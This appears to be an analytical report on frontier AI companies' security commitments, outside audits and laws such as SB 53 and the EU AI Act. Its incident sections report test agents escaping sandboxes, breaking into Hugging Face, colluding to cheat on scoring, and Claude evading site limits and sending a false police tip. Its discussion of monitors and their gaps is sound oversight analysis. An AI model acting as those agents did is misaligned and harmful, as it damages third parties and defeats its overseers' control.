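*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, defined five commonly used security levels according to the attackers each should stop. Level 2 covers professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 adds organised crime and insiders, level 4 adds most operations by states with leading hacking capabilities, and level 5 adds those states' top-priority operations.

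| Company and text | What triggers stronger security | Whom or what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 standard as amended in May 2025 | A model that could help people with basic training make known weapons of mass destruction | Criminals, corporate spies and most other non-state attackers, and employees without access to systems that process weights |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | A High rating | A list of practices, including layered defences, restricted access and outside audits, with no named class of attacker |
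| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 | Separate thresholds for misuse and for automated AI research | RAND level 2 for misuse, level 3 or 4 for AI research |

Google DeepMind's security commitment is the easiest of the three to compare with an outside standard, but the company presents its levels as recommendations for the whole field and says they reduce risk only if other developers do the same. Anthropic names the attackers it means to stop, so an auditor has something to test. Its further security goals are in its non-binding Frontier Safety Roadmap. OpenAI's list of practices is the hardest commitment to fail, because a company can follow every practice on it and still lose its weights to a determined group.

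Outsiders can verify hardly any of this. Anyone with an account can test a filter, but they can't test the security of the weights without attacking the company. Anthropic's description of its spring work omits how many accounts lost access and how many kept it. An auditor with the company's permission can read the access lists and hire people to attempt a theft. Everyone else can learn of a breach only if it becomes public, which a competent thief would try to prevent.

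### The insiders whom Anthropic left out

Anthropic's policy used to sort safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company first activated the third level on 22 May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. In the announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You*, it said the level's security standard involved measures that "make it harder to steal model weights". Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect eight days before the launch, had narrowed that standard.

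The earlier text listed employees among the attackers whom ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 2.2 kept only "basic" insiders, meaning people without access to systems that process weights. It excluded insiders working for a state. It also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have lasting access to such systems or can request temporary access, regardless of their skill.

Anthropic presented the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, objected at the time that nobody outside the company knew how many employees had such access, and that the number could be large if it included everyone who worked with weights without going through a restricted interface. The policy already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, on the grounds that a model at this level would add little to what they can do. That argument is much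 weaker for insiders, because a state able to break into Anthropic probably has its own weapons scientists, while an employee who steals a model could pass it to people who have none.

The narrower text has some merit. People who work on weights need access to them, and Anthropic might not have been able to honestly claim that it could stop all of them. Two-person approval still applied to the excluded employees, and the later cuts in standing access may have made the group smaller. But the standard no longer required Anthropic to be able to stop them. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would have failed its old standard on 22 May, because after the revision it no longer had to meet it. Anthropic weakened the standard to fit its existing controls and faced little consequence beyond criticism.

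### The escape from OpenAI's test environment

Companies test a model's hacking skills by giving it software to break into. OpenAI ran such tests in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the intended restrictions: many tasks ran without internet access, software packages came through an internal service instead of the public internet, and agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) were supposed to have no contact with each other. OpenAI describes these restrictions as features of its test environment, not as terms of its Preparedness Framework.

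In July 2026 the restrictions failed. Agents used previously unknown flaws in the package service to get onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, with GPT-5.6 Sol playing a smaller part.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Greenblatt, a contractor, on its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

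The warnings had started two months earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents gained unintended internet access | An internal team saw some of this activity around that time, but leaders handling the July incident did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
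| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that the package service had been taken over | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and reported a flaw to its maker |
| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resumed, and agents were online again within about a day | Nothing, as it had not noticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, as it had not noticed |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised another alert | Began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

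Detection therefore came 11 days after the renewed internet access and eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI wrote the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. By then the attack was over, and OpenAI had not stopped it. METR found that activity declined after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish. Under the hypothetical cap from earlier in this section, 11 days would have been enough to copy out a whole model.

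OpenAI also had software monitors that might have shortened the delay. They read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and OpenAI already ran them on many training runs and most internal coding, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and the response on 27 June had been to carry on.

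In response, OpenAI blocked the test, removed the package service from the research environment and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running the research model's family and locked down its weights, but six days later they found one more copy in use. High-risk code must now run in stronger sandboxes behind two separate network barriers. OpenAI also now requires the reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. If responders can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

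Most of what the public knows about the warnings comes from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is based on the company's report, and METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or repairs. OpenAI's admissions are credible because they embarrass the company, but its claims about the new defences deserve more caution. OpenAI does say, however, that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings of its own inquiry.

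### Anthropic's open connections

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the test environment and mistakenly left it connected to the internet, so Claude could reach those systems without breaking out. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

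The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed at least one case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this fourth case, which occurred in January and which staff found only in August, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In the spring it had redirected about 150 product engineers to a security drive, but it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by partners. It now asks partners to keep hacking tests offline by default, check the configuration before every test and confirm that each task can be solved. Internally, it added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the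 task and alerts a person.

Sometimes the open connection was deliberate. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, following its usual practice, which it has since changed. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The only limit in these runs was the instruction about what to attack, so no barrier failed.

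In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a broader problem, with four kinds of cases: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting data that required a fee or access token, and evading limits on a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier cases.

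Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October that Claude had sent them a false tip about a homicide, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Fortune and The Business Times reported that month that the tip dated from July and that the police called the two-month delay in telling them unacceptable.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company plans to keep access off until it can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press's *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

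### Faulty barriers or poor watching?

At OpenAI, the first escape was a failure of infrastructure. The company had tested the sandbox, and even the maker of the package service did not know about the flaws. The agents were also harder to contain because there were so many of them. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 86 percent. Once the agents could exchange messages, hundreds could use a way out that one had found.

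Norms, meaning habits about who watches a test, who passes on a warning and who may stop the test, better explain why the episode lasted so long. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough, since OpenAI shut down and rebuilt the service a week later and new agents still got out. Resuming on 7 July, before the people in charge understood how agents had been communicating, was the more damaging decision. Another team had seen signs of this communication in late May.

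The strongest defence of the staff involved is that a hacking test is supposed to look like hacking, so an alarm during one is ambiguous. OpenAI also had a good reason to switch off the filters that block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure what the model could do. That reason doesn't apply to the monitors, which could have tracked the model's reasoning without limiting the measurement.

Anthropic's failures in its partner's tests were almost entirely of the second kind. A check before each test would have found the open connection. The October cases are more mixed because Claude worked around existing restrictions, but weak monitoring again explains why the company took so long to notice.

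The fixes only partly replace habits with controls. Anthropic's classifier acts without waiting for a person to decide. OpenAI's 30-minute rule still depends on an engineer being willing to halt expensive work, although the company is building a system to end tests automatically if nobody responds. Anthropic's internet ban is simple and effective while it lasts, but the company decides when its condition for lifting the ban has been met. The ban also covers only evaluations, while the October report included cases from everyday internal use.

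## Outside evaluators and auditors

Outside reviewers could check the companies' own accounts of incidents like those of 2026, but "independent review" can mean at least four different jobs. An evaluator tests a model for dangerous capabilities. A certifier checks that a company has an orderly system for managing something, usually information security. A reviewer reads the company's own report on a model's risks and judges whether the evidence supports it. An auditor checks whether the company did what its safety framework requires. A company can pass one of these reviews even if nobody has attempted the other three.

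An outside check raises p in the enforcement model only if the reviewer looks in the right place, recognises the fault and is free to report it. If the chances of these steps were, for illustration, 50, 40 and 50 percent, a review would expose a breach 10 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent assumed for an outside check in the earlier table.

### Who pays, and what a bad finding can do

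The table describes common practice, though individual contracts differ.

| Kind of review | Who chooses and pays | Usual access | What the public sees | Can a bad finding stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model for dangerous capabilities | The company chooses private evaluators; companies and charities pay them. Governments fund their own institutes | The model, through a software interface | A summary in the system card, sometimes a report by the evaluator | Only if the company decides to stop |
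| Certifying a management system | The company | Policies, records and samples of controls | Usually the certificate, without the detailed findings | No, but the certifier can withhold the certificate |
| Reviewing a risk report | The company invites the reviewer; payment varies | The report and the evidence the company supplies | The report, often with redactions, and the reviewer's opinion | Only if the company decides to stop |
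| Auditing compliance with a framework | The company, unless a law provides otherwise | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the contract allows | Only if the framework, a contract or a law provides for it |

Companies have a lot of influence in every row. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies of early audits in which many supposedly external reviews were hybrids: the developer picked and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and might have been able to veto the publication of bad results. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the same holds for frontier AI, and developers also largely control how people interpret the results.

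Government institutes don't need the companies' money, but they need the companies' cooperation to test an unreleased model. They are also much larger than the private evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts the UK AI Security Institute at more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It puts METR at 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive, at 15 to 20.

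Certification is the most mature of these reviews and the least relevant to catastrophic risk. Some leading developers hire conventional auditors for SOC 2, an accountants' examination of how a company protects data, and companies widely use ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. These reviews can show that a company controls access to its systems systematically, but they were not designed to establish whether a determined group could steal a model's weights or whether a filter would stop a jailbreak. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that outside assessment of such AI-specific problems was far less developed.

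Accountants have started to adapt to AI agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and AIUC (a company that sets standards for AI agents). It pairs a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

### Testing a model in days or weeks

In a typical pre-release test, the company gives an evaluator access to a near-final version of the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The evaluator runs a set of tasks, scores the answers and sends the company the results. The company usually summarises them in the system card and decides for itself whether to release the model.

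With black-box access, evaluators see only what goes into the model and what comes out. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access includes the weights. When *Frontier AI Auditing* surveyed the field at the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Its many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who know these limits first-hand but would also gain work if companies followed the paper's advice.

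A few companies had given more access to METR, Apollo Research, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The known access went no deeper than API testing, some unpublished documents, the model's written reasoning, versions of the model without the usual refusals, one staff interview and private assurances from the company.

Early access rarely began more than a few weeks before launch, and companies often compressed the testing into days. Short windows matter most for rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts, and API limits allow an evaluator 400 attempts a day. The evaluator has about an 18 percent chance of seeing the failure within five days, and about an 89 percent chance within eight weeks.

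Evaluators also lose time to mundane problems. Some API faults appear only after hours of testing. When their servers are busy, companies sometimes substitute a weaker version of the model without telling anyone. An update in the middle of a test can invalidate the results. Companies have often declined to promise that they won't train on the evaluators' questions, and such training could spoil the same test for the next model.

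Even with more time, testers can show only that a model is at least as dangerous as the worst behaviour they brought out. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. A bad result is therefore much more informative than a clean one, and companies also have more reason to dispute it.

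What becomes public about an outside evaluation depends on contracts that are usually confidential. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers, which makes it hard to ask them what they did. The UK institute publishes more than most government bodies. A private evaluator that wants early access to a developer's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one, even if nobody threatens to withdraw access.

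### METR's reading of Anthropic's risk report

Reviewing a risk report is more closely tied to the release decision than testing is. The report contains the company's argument that it can go ahead with the release, so a gap in that argument directly affects the decision.

In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would themselves undermine people's work or oversight. METR examined Anthropic's method, test results, deployment information and descriptions of its safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts this review among the first audits at the lowest of four assurance levels, and describes that level as the peak of current practice. METR has also read the unredacted version of a company's safety document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

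OpenAI did something similar when it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Outside reviewers commented on drafts of OpenAI's risk assessment, especially on the company's attempts to make the model more dangerous through further training.

This kind of review is good at catching weak reasoning but much worse at catching missing evidence, because the reviewer mostly sees what the company chooses to supply. At the second assurance level, auditors would rely less on the company's statements and look at the organisation as a whole. At the fourth level, they could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

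### Checking whether a company followed its framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance (whether a company follows its framework) from adequacy (whether the framework and how the company applies it are good enough for the risks). By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. Illinois has since made annual audits mandatory for large developers from 2028.

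Compliance checks bear most directly on whether companies keep their promises, but they also have the thinnest track record. At the start of 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* reported no known established precedent for outside assessment of a frontier company's internal processes or risk culture. The wording of the promises is part of the problem. An auditor can test a statement such as "two employees must approve access to the weights" by inspecting logs and trying to get access alone, but can do very little with a promise of "appropriate" or "sufficient" safeguards beyond asking how the company decided.

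A favourable compliance review can also mislead people about a weak framework. Anthropic narrowed its security requirements eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, so an auditor checking compliance at launch would have used the narrower text. Even a thorough and honest audit could have left out the sophisticated insiders whom the earlier text covered. Judging whether it was wise to exclude them would require an adequacy review.

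### Evaluators inside the company

Many of the failures in the previous section could not be detected through an API. Nobody could have discovered from outside the company, for example, that OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover its hacking tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) therefore recommends giving evaluators access comparable to that of employees who do similar work, usually in the company's offices.

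METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This suggests that Anthropic's own staff had missed faults that an outsider could find. The assessment doesn't show how many weaknesses remained in the parts METR did not examine.

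The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in was harder. METR and Redwood Research had six days on site and could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. With more than 70,000 messages and files to read, three investigators would each have had to cover nearly 3,900 a day. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

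| | METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pilot | Investigation of an incident |
| Time | Three weeks, one person | Six days on site |
| Subject | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face |
| Main limit | Narrow scope | No queries to the model, no direct infrastructure access |
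| Result | Several new weaknesses found | A public account of how the agents behaved |

Charnock and colleagues want these visits to become continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not embarrassing findings, and the evaluator would tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency. This process would give a bad finding more force than a paragraph in a system card, but it would still rely on publicity and escalation.

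Companies understandably worry that outside evaluators working in their offices may come across trade secrets unrelated to the assessment, or documents that expose the company to lawsuits, and will take up staff time. These problems are probably manageable, since banks and nuclear plants already have on-site inspectors.

Kalkar and colleagues worry instead that inspectors who work inside a company on its terms may come to see safety as the company does. They report that arguments over publishing findings had already begun after Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. Several of them work for organisations that promote or provide AI evaluation, so they have an interest in the outcome. But the publication terms they point to are important, because p barely rises if the evaluator cannot publish.

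### How promises of outside access have changed

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, promised to enable external research and government access. The April 2025 version commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators only "when available and feasible", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. This weakens the promise because OpenAI decides what is feasible, and a company in a hurry will often conclude that outside testing is not feasible.

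The 2026 frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind leave the companies similar discretion, providing for external evaluation "as appropriate", a phrase that also appears in the Seoul text. The Seoul signatories had affirmed external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses, as part of current best practice. An outsider could hardly prove that a company had broken any of these commitments.

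Although OpenAI loosened its written commitments on outside evaluation in 2025, it admitted METR to its offices in 2026. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised such evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support.

These are the strongest access promises any of the companies has made, but they are statements by chief executives. An auditor who checked Anthropic or OpenAI against the framework wording quoted here would not be testing these promises. The two companies also made them in the weeks after the hacking incidents, when refusing would have looked bad. In the model's terms, S was unusually high and may not stay that high.

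### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 made outside review a joint promise by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's four steps.

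The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed on the deadlines in the right-hand column. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended on its behalf.

| Step | What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure models don't hack or reach systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
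| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all three groups and ensure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

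The deadlines are useful because outsiders can ask on 1 January whether each company has hired someone, but a company that hasn't faces no penalty. In the White House statement, quoted in the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post), the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting on time. A company could also meet every December deadline and never receive an audit report because, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

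The order of the dates is also odd, because the auditor arrives up to a month before the minimum standards, which the company writes itself. Until then the auditor may have little to audit against, though it could usefully comment on the drafts. If it also helps to write them, it will later be judging its own work.

The accord's third step also does not specify which kind of review the company must buy. An evaluator who attacks the controls and an accountant who samples the paperwork could both claim to assess whether the controls work. Neither would necessarily check whether the company had kept the promises in its safety framework. The findings go to the board committee, and under the four steps the public depends on what the committee or the company chooses to release.

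### The auditors' objections

Auditors of technology companies have criticised the accord on similar grounds. Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes the assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with reviews of very different quality. She gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods and have others review the quality of their work.

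In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a second auditor is explicit about the commercial interest, arguing that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors, who can be undercut by careless competitors. Rules on qualifications would help established firms such as Schellman win this work, but might exclude small research groups like METR that have done the most to show what a model can do.

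The criticism is still an accurate description of the accord. A company that can choose any reviewer and any scope can choose a review it expects to pass. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has already partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice. This partnership may add evaluators, who are badly needed, but the accord has no rule for whether an evaluator with commercial ties to Anthropic could count as its independent auditor. Other ways of paying auditors, such as through a common fund or insurers, would weaken those ties.

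### A voluntary start or an industry body

The best argument for starting without a law is that it is faster. If the companies keep to their dates, six of them will have hired auditors within three months of signing, while the compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away. Audit methods are also immature, and a law that fixed them now might force everyone to keep running poor tests. A voluntary round could show which forms of access work before a law requires them.

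Duball reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start", and according to the accord's text, codifying the steps in law may make sense over time. Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions open, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, sees it as balancing regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

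Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia told the Associated Press that the recent hacking incidents are a reason to put less faith in self-policing. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken some of the accord's measures in some form, or promised to. For those measures, the accord adds a date and a presidential audience. That raises S a little, because a company that broke its promise would embarrass itself in front of the White House, but only for as long as the White House cares.

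The case for voluntary audits is strongest if the first audits produce bad findings that the companies publish and act on. Until that happens, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether clean reports only reflected easy audits.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a permanent US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). OpenAI was also backing a House bill to require outside assessment. Musk suggested that rivals, including several Chinese companies, test each other's models, which OpenAI and Anthropic had already tried on a small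 scale in 2025. Rivals have the skills and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, or to be lenient in the hope of the same treatment.

A common body would remove the worst feature of the accord, because companies could no longer choose their own reviewers. It would still need some power over companies that failed its tests. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She said they would need measurement standards, channels for reporting failed checks, a duty to fix problems and clear responsibilities. FINRA has power over brokers because most American brokers must belong to it to deal with the public. An AI company that disliked its test results could leave a voluntary body and release the model anyway.

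## Laws that bind a company to its published text

Unlike a voluntary industry body, a law that covers a company is not something the company can leave. California's SB 53 is the most direct of the laws that build on company frameworks. It requires a large developer to follow its own framework and allows the state to take the developer to court if it doesn't.

### California's SB 53, step by step

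Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

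Such a company must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The framework addresses catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own, or evading control. The company only has to describe its approach to each subject. The law sets no minimum standard, so an undemanding approach can be lawful.

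The company must then comply with what it wrote, and this duty makes a voluntary document enforceable. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

When the company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework. An ordinary system card can serve as this report. The company also sends summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and these are exempt from public records requests.

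The company has to review its framework at least once a year. It has thirty days after a material modification to publish the new text and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification", so the company is the first to decide which edits count.

The company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow. For example, the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

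Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

Earlier drafts of the California law were stricter. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version that required annual outside audits of compliance, starting in 2030 so that the auditing industry had time to grow. The final law requires companies only to describe how they use outside assessors. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

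In the invented example in the first section, a law added $100 million to the sanction for dropping a filter. One violation of SB 53 adds at most $1 million. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, that raises the cost of breaking the promise from $5.1 million to $5.2 million. The original $10 million penalty would have raised it to only $6.1 million. The real effect could be larger, because a state lawsuit also damages a company's reputation and the law has no rule for counting violations. A prosecutor might argue that every day without a required safeguard is a separate violation.

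The fine alone is still very small for these companies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

### The European Union and New York

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety and security chapter commit to writing a framework, applying it and keeping it up to date. Those that don't sign have the same duties under the Act and must show in some other way that they meet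 them.

The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must follow | Its published framework | The Act's own duties, with the Code as one way to meet them | Its published framework |
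| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Depends on severity | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | European Commission | Attorney General |
| Timetable as enacted | In force since 1 January 2026 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |

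The maximum fine under European law, 3 percent of revenue, is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Adding that fine to the sanction in the invented example raises the expected cost of breaking the promise to $65.1 million, given a one-in-ten chance of detection. An actual fine could be far below the maximum, but under European law a company can at least face a loss on the scale of what it gains by launching early.

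The EU rules also apply to more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. They cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, for example, while the state laws concentrate on mass casualties and billion-dollar damage.

Outside testing has been harder to write into law. The AI Act does not mandate third-party evaluations. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, originally required them, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was removed before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December.

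The state laws may not last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws it considers cumbersome.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model acts against its developer's intentions.

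According to Gallagher, the introduction to OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex stated that the company was activating the safeguards associated with a High cybersecurity rating. Much later in the report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and interpreted it to mean that a High cybersecurity rating triggers the misalignment safeguards only if the model can also work on its own over long periods. OpenAI said the model lacked this ability, but also said it had no robust way to evaluate it.

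Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking California's new law and that OpenAI disputed this. The Midas Project is a party to the dispute, so its account of the wording is not neutral, but the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

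OpenAI's interpretation makes some practical sense, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to do damage. But it makes the safeguards depend on an ability the company can't measure reliably. OpenAI could have settled the question by applying the safeguards anyway, as it had done with ChatGPT agent when the evidence was inconclusive.

SB 53 has a good-faith exception to its ban on misleading the public, but not to its requirement that a company comply with its framework. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably believed its interpretation, the exception could protect it against a charge of misleading the public. A court could still find that OpenAI broke its framework, though good faith might reduce the penalty.

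No independent body can resolve such a disagreement before a model is released, and afterwards only the Attorney General can take it to court under SB 53. The dispute began with an admission in OpenAI's own safety report, which shows how disclosure raises p in the enforcement model.

The Midas Project challenged Google on similar grounds that month. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. It is hard to call an increase of more than 50 points immaterial. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then said Google had run more, which confirmed the launch was safe.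 A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects, based on the timing, that Deep Think had already been running on it.

### The lawsuits over the hacking incidents

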